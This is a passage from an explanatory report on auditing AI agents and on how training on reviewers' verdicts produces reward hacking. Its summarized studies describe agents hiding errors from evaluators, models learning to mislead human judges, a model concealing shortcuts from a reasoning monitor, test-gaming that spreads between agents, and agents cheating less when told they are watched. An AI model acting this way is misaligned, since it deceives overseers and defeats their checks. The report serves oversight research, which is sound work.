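The 300 reviews are still worth doing. They would probably expose a monitor that had stopped working. If it had missed 200 bad runs, the chance that the sample would contain none of them is about 0.2%. The reviews might also turn up a kind of failure that nobody had told the monitor to look for. The shop could learn more from them by drawing more heavily from runs that scored just below the monitor's cut-off, as long as it weights the results accordingly and still includes some low-scoring runs, because an agent that convincingly declares a refusal might get a very low suspicion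 score.

### Auditing what people understand

An AI company's own research may involve so many agent runs that even the flagged ones are too many to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes instead checking, for a sample of the work, whether the people responsible for it understand it.

Human review of code appears to be declining. In open-source AI projects, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code have fallen since early 2024, before coding agents were common. By June 2026, the rate was 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and 46% for changes without. Fewer comments don't prove that people understand the code less, and open-source projects may differ from the leading companies.

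Each audit examines a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains a model. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. Independent auditors study the code, results and decision records, then call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people have to explain the work in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without using AI to analyze it or to answer for them.

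At least one person must be able to answer each question about the design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its choices. The standard is lower for the findings, and nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field doesn't know. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap.

Auditors could choose contributions for their importance or novelty, to cover different parts of the company, or because the records suggest that people paid little attention. Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to choose some at random or by stratified sampling, so that the company can follow trends. Auditors may drop other candidates after a first look, but they must audit every contribution selected by sampling, because dropping those that seemed fine would distort the failure rate.

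Their table gives the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure:

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a fraction p of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n audits all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits per quarter as a modest budget. If 25% of contributions would fail, the chance that all 17 audits pass is 0.75¹⁷, or 0.75%.

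The table assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognize every one. But one overstretched team might account for most of the failures, and if auditors recognized only 65% of them, they would need 26 audits instead of 17. Finding a single failure also wouldn't show that a quarter of the work is poorly understood, because 17 audits would find at least one 58% of the time even if the true rate were 5%. The proposal treats a failure as a reason to look more closely, and one failure can't justify much more than that.

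No company has tried these audits, so nobody knows how consistently auditors would grade them. A pass also wouldn't show that the work is correct, because people can understand an experiment well and still miss a bug in it.

### Common faults and rare disasters

Sampling works well for faults that happen often. If an agent makes some mistake in 20% of its runs, the rate in a random sample of 300 runs will usually be within 4.5 percentage points of the true rate. That is accurate enough to compare two agents that differ widely, or to see whether a new instruction has helped.

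Suppose the shop's agent has two faults. In 2% of runs it misstates a delivery date, which costs the shop about $1 in goodwill. In one run in 10,000 it sends a stranger the whole customer list, which costs $1 million. A review of 300 random runs has a 99.8% chance of finding the first fault but only a 3% chance of finding the second. Over 10,000 runs, the first costs about $200 and the second, on average, $1 million.

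The formula treats both faults alike because it counts failures without considering how serious they are. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) acknowledges the same shortcoming in its more elaborate method for limiting the chance of failures that testing hasn't revealed. Meletis and colleagues describe a remedy from disease control, which is to multiply the chance of missing an infection by the cost of missing it, then weigh the result against the cost of more testing. The shop could do this for disasters it can imagine, but it would have to guess how likely they are.

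Estimating how often a rare failure occurs takes even more runs than detecting it. According to *SCARCE* (2026), estimating a failure rate of about one in 100,000 by plain random sampling requires ten million samples, enough to see about a hundred failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times.

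Both papers explore ways to reduce the number of runs needed. The second uses importance sampling, in which testers run an altered version of the model that fails more often and then correct for the alteration. Suppose every kind of failure is 1,000 times as likely in the altered version. If 1,000 runs produce 100 failures, each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is 0.1 in 1,000, or one in 10,000.

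The method can go badly wrong if the altered version rarely produces some failure that the original does. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) guards against this by including some ordinary questions in tests that concentrate on the kinds models most often get wrong. Neither approach helps with finished runs, because both require new ones.

Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a prompt that produces a harmless reply once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. These chances accumulate across prompts. If each of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance, the probability of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

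They estimate this chance, p, for each test prompt and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a much larger number of prompts. With 900 test prompts, 86% of their forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 misuse prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

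A factor of ten is a good margin of error for forecasting something nobody has yet seen, but a wide one for a safety decision. The line depends on only ten points, and the method assumes that real users' prompts will resemble the test prompts. Most of these experiments involved single replies. To use the method on agents, a developer would have to repeat each task many times from the same starting state, which is practical for a refund but much less so for a 19-hour run.

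When failures are rare and severe, checking every run protects the shop more than reviewing a larger sample. Khurdi likewise recommends a check at the moment an agent commits an irreversible change. The check has to cover more than the obvious action. On the approval task, a rule that blocked only status changes would have let through 18 of the held-out models' 20 damaging runs.

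## What agents learn when they are trained on judgments of finished work

A shop that audits its refund agent can also use the verdicts to train the next version. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward is a reviewer's verdict, training favors whatever the reviewer approves, including bad work that the reviewer mistakes for good.

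Suppose a judge model catches 95 of every 100 bad runs. The other five get full reward, so training makes runs like them more common and the kinds of bad runs the judge catches rarer. After enough training, the same judge might catch only half of the bad runs. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

### The robot hand

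*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early case of training agents on human judgments instead of a written scoring rule. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the agent's reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard way to train chatbots.

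Another simulated robot, trained to grasp an object, learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers could fix this only because someone had noticed it. They added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the run

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards when evaluators see only part of what happened. Each run has a true value and an apparent value, which is what the evaluator would infer from the visible part. Lang and colleagues compare the agent that looks best with the agent that is truly best, and define two ways the first can go wrong:

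- In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate the agent's runs by more than they overestimate the best agent's, and the runs look better on average.
- In overjustification, evaluators underestimate the agent's runs by less than they underestimate the best agent's, but the runs are worse on average. The agent has paid too much to make its good work visible.

In their examples, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The numbers below are invented. In the first case, an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with an error in the log is worth −2, and a failure whose error the agent has hidden is worth −3, because the user has to discover it later. An agent that leaves errors visible is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2), or 2, on average, and one that hides them is worth 1.5.

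When the log contains no message, the evaluator thinks there is a one-third chance that the agent hid a failure, which is worth −3, and a two-thirds chance that it never tried, which is worth 0. The evaluator therefore values an empty log at −1 instead of −3, and values the agent that hides errors at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1), or 2.5.

In the second case, the installation always succeeds and normally leaves no message. The agent can turn on detailed logging, but the evaluator dislikes reading the log, so success is worth 5 with it and 6 without it. If the evaluator thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, the evaluator will value a silent success at only 3.

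| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value | Result of training on appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 2 | 2 | |
| Hides errors | 1.5 | 2.5 | Preferred: deceptive inflation |
| Installs silently | 6 | 3 | |
| Installs with a long log | 5 | 5 | Preferred: overjustification |

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these faults must occur whenever the agent that looks best isn't truly the best. An agent's average apparent value equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. An agent that is worse than the best one but looks better must therefore have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator and that training learns the evaluator's preferences perfectly.

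Making the evaluator more trusting or more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. In the first example, an evaluator who suspected hidden failures more than two-thirds of the time would stop rewarding them. But in the second example, suspicion makes the long log worthwhile. And in the researchers' version, where installations can fail, a very trusting evaluator leads the agent to skip the installation.

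Lang and colleagues also tried a learning algorithm that accounts for what the evaluator couldn't see. The agent then chose the best action in three of four tests, compared with none under ordinary RLHF, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. The method requires knowing exactly what the evaluator believes. Their analysis leaves out agents that describe their own results, so it doesn't cover the overclaims found in deployed agents' reports.

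### Evaluators who approved more wrong work

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the idea with people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and in the other, it wrote a program. The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests.

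For the questions, the reward came from a model that imitated human judgments of either similar arguments or chatbot replies in general. For the programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because they had noticed that people usually write two or three simple tests. To measure how often people approved wrong work, the researchers used only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

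| Task and source of reward | Wrong work approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, judgments of chatbot replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's approval of the models' work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct work barely changed. The students who judged the programs spent slightly longer on those written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors in judging them. Those programs were harder to read, and faulty ones could pass every test a student wrote, whereas faulty programs written before training typically failed the first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' work improved and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

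The question-answering results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model in training saw so little of the story that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer, so it could still learn to sound right without learning to answer correctly.

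Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question experiments with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The newer model didn't reward hack with the cut stories either, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original result. They didn't repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

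The question experiments are therefore poor evidence about RLHF with well-informed evaluators, but better evidence about reviewers who see only the agent's argument, which is much like reading only a final report. The programming result is more convincing because passing two tests is a partial measure of whether a program is correct.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A developer who finds that an agent takes shortcuts might penalize it for writing about them. Google did this by accident in the training run mentioned earlier, a small one that wasn't part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't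 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 by the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

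In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. It doesn't establish that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which ordinary training might have produced anyway. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help separate the penalty's effect from that of ordinary training.

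Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* gives the run as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy may not be enough to keep models from hiding reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models learned to conceal reward hacking in their reasoning even though the penalty applied only to their final actions. The concealment carried over to new tasks.

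### Cheating that spreads without training

Vaid's own experiments suggest that verdicts can change agents' behavior even without training to adjust the models' weights. Each agent received a programming problem where one visible test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass all the tests. Agents were instructed not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

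Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed teammates' earlier programs and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw a cheating program the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat afterwards only partly stopped agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. Agents may have taken acceptance as permission. The file also showed them working code that passed a test no honest program could pass, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat.

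After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one accepted. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% and 32%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the effect depends on the model. It may also depend on the setup, since every problem involved code and a test that honest work had to fail, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A company whose agents read one another's past work should still be careful about what it marks as accepted. Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

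### Audits as a deterrent

Random audits can find bad runs and, if the verdicts feed into training, can also make faked work less rewarding than honest work. Suppose a run gets a reward of 1 if it passes review and 0 if it fails. Honest work averages 0.6 because the agent sometimes fails. Faked work passes a shallow review 80% of the time, so without audits it averages 0.8 and training favors it.

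Now suppose a deep audit examines a share *a* of runs, always recognizes a fake and gives it a penalty of 1, for a reward of −1. Faking then earns:

0.8 × (1 − a) − 1 × a = 0.8 − 1.8a

This falls below 0.6 when a is greater than 0.2/1.8, or about 11%. Auditing one run in eight would therefore be enough. The threshold moves if any of the assumptions changes:

| Change | Share of runs to audit |
|---|---|
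| None | 11% |
| The audit wrongly condemns 10% of honest runs | 12% |
| The audit catches only 65% of fakes, and the rest face the shallow review | 17% |
| Fakes pass the shallow review 95% of the time | 18% |
| A caught fake earns 0 instead of −1 | 25% |
| The task is hard, and honest work earns only 0.3 | 28% |

The last row matters most in practice, because an average of 0.6 can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 on the easy half of the tasks and 0.3 on the hard half. With audits of 12% of runs, faking earns 0.58. An agent that works honestly on easy tasks and fakes the hard ones averages 0.74, compared with 0.6 for honest work throughout. The shop would need to audit hard tasks more often.

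In theory, a larger penalty reduces the number of audits needed to deter faking, and with a penalty of 100, auditing 0.2% of runs is enough. But the agent could then fake 500 runs with a 37% chance that no audit catches any of them, so training might reinforce faking for a long time before the first penalty. A larger penalty would also do much more damage in the rare cases where an auditor wrongly condemns an honest run.

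The model also assumes that an agent can't tell which runs will be audited. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to one test telling the agent that the test measured its behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one test environment. If an agent fakes only when it expects no audit, audits will find little faking and deter little of it. If the auditor picks runs at random after they finish, an agent can't predict which ones will be picked, though it might still be able to tell training from real work.

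Finally, the agent may learn to make fakes that the audit misses, as Google's model learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. The audit's catch rate then falls during training, so developers have to keep measuring it. In this example, once the audit catches fewer than one fake in nine, faking earns the agent more reward on average than honest work, even if the shop audits every run.

### Judging after the consequences

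In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer who wants a television with 8K resolution may give the chatbot a high rating for saying a model has it, then discover that it doesn't. A chatbot trained on such ratings learns to make products sound better than they are. One proposed remedy is to delay the rating until the evaluator knows what happened next.

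Waiting for real customers to regret their purchases would be slow and unfair to them, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. A language model predicts what the customer would buy and whether the product would meet the customer's needs, and the evaluator sees the prediction before giving a rating. The simulation can be imperfect, but the chatbot's claims must not influence how the simulation describes the product, or the chatbot could inflate the simulated result as well.

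A language model stood in for the customer and the evaluator during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. They measure true benefit as −1 for a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
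| Customer's rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row would have given a developer no warning. Customers liked both chatbots equally until they learned what they had bought.

The main drawback is the need for a simulator. It is easy to look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but much harder to predict whether a change to a program will cause trouble next year. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations will need more elaborate simulations. Baron and Hershey found that knowing how a decision turned out can also bias how it is judged. Luck should mostly average out over thousands of training runs, but a rare disaster may never appear in the simulations.

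### Approving steps by foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. An overseer judges each action by how useful it seems likely to be, without seeing what came of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow, so an agent can learn to set up a later reward. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval.

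In one experiment, an agent first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program that has to pass them. The agent is rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for writing thorough ones. Under ordinary training, it learned to make the program easy to write by choosing correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer is the same.

For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for writing any correct tests, and its program then earns 1 if the tests are trivial and 0.6 on average if they are thorough. Ordinary training favors the trivial tests because they lead to a total of 2 rather than 1.6. MONA ignores the program's reward when it trains the first step and adds the overseer's approval to the tests' reward. If that approval is 0.5 for thorough tests and 0.1 for trivial ones, thorough tests earn 1.5 and trivial ones 1.1, so training favors the thorough tests. The overseer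 only has to prefer thorough tests and doesn't need to recognize the trick.

In the experiment, the agent trained with MONA earned less reward but did much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept out of training.

MONA has three drawbacks. It doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, so an agent could still learn to write a false final report if the overseer believed it. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Finally, the overseer's approval has to rest on judgment alone, because multi-step hacks can return if it depends on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend training today's systems with MONA, because these systems can do only limited harm. They present it as preparation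 for much more capable ones.

### Checks kept out of training

Wen et al. and Farquhar et al. discovered the reward hacking because they had better tests that weren't used in training. A developer can do the same by withholding some checks from training. If the reward rises but the results on those checks don't improve, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the reviewer.

The withheld checks have to differ in kind from the ones used in training. In the programming experiment, the students' tests were also new to the model, but faulty programs passed them because they were simple, like the two tests that had supplied the reward. The full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, exposed the faults. Similarly, a detector that works on one model may fail on another. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method based on a model's internal activations. It had recognized flawed programs almost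 perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

A developer who withholds checks from training gives up information that could have improved the agent, and the checks become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 70%, and picks the one that does best on 100 withheld tasks. If the versions' errors are independent, the winner will score about 79% on average, by luck. If the developer also retrains the agent until it passes the withheld tasks, those tasks have become part of training, and the developer needs new ones.
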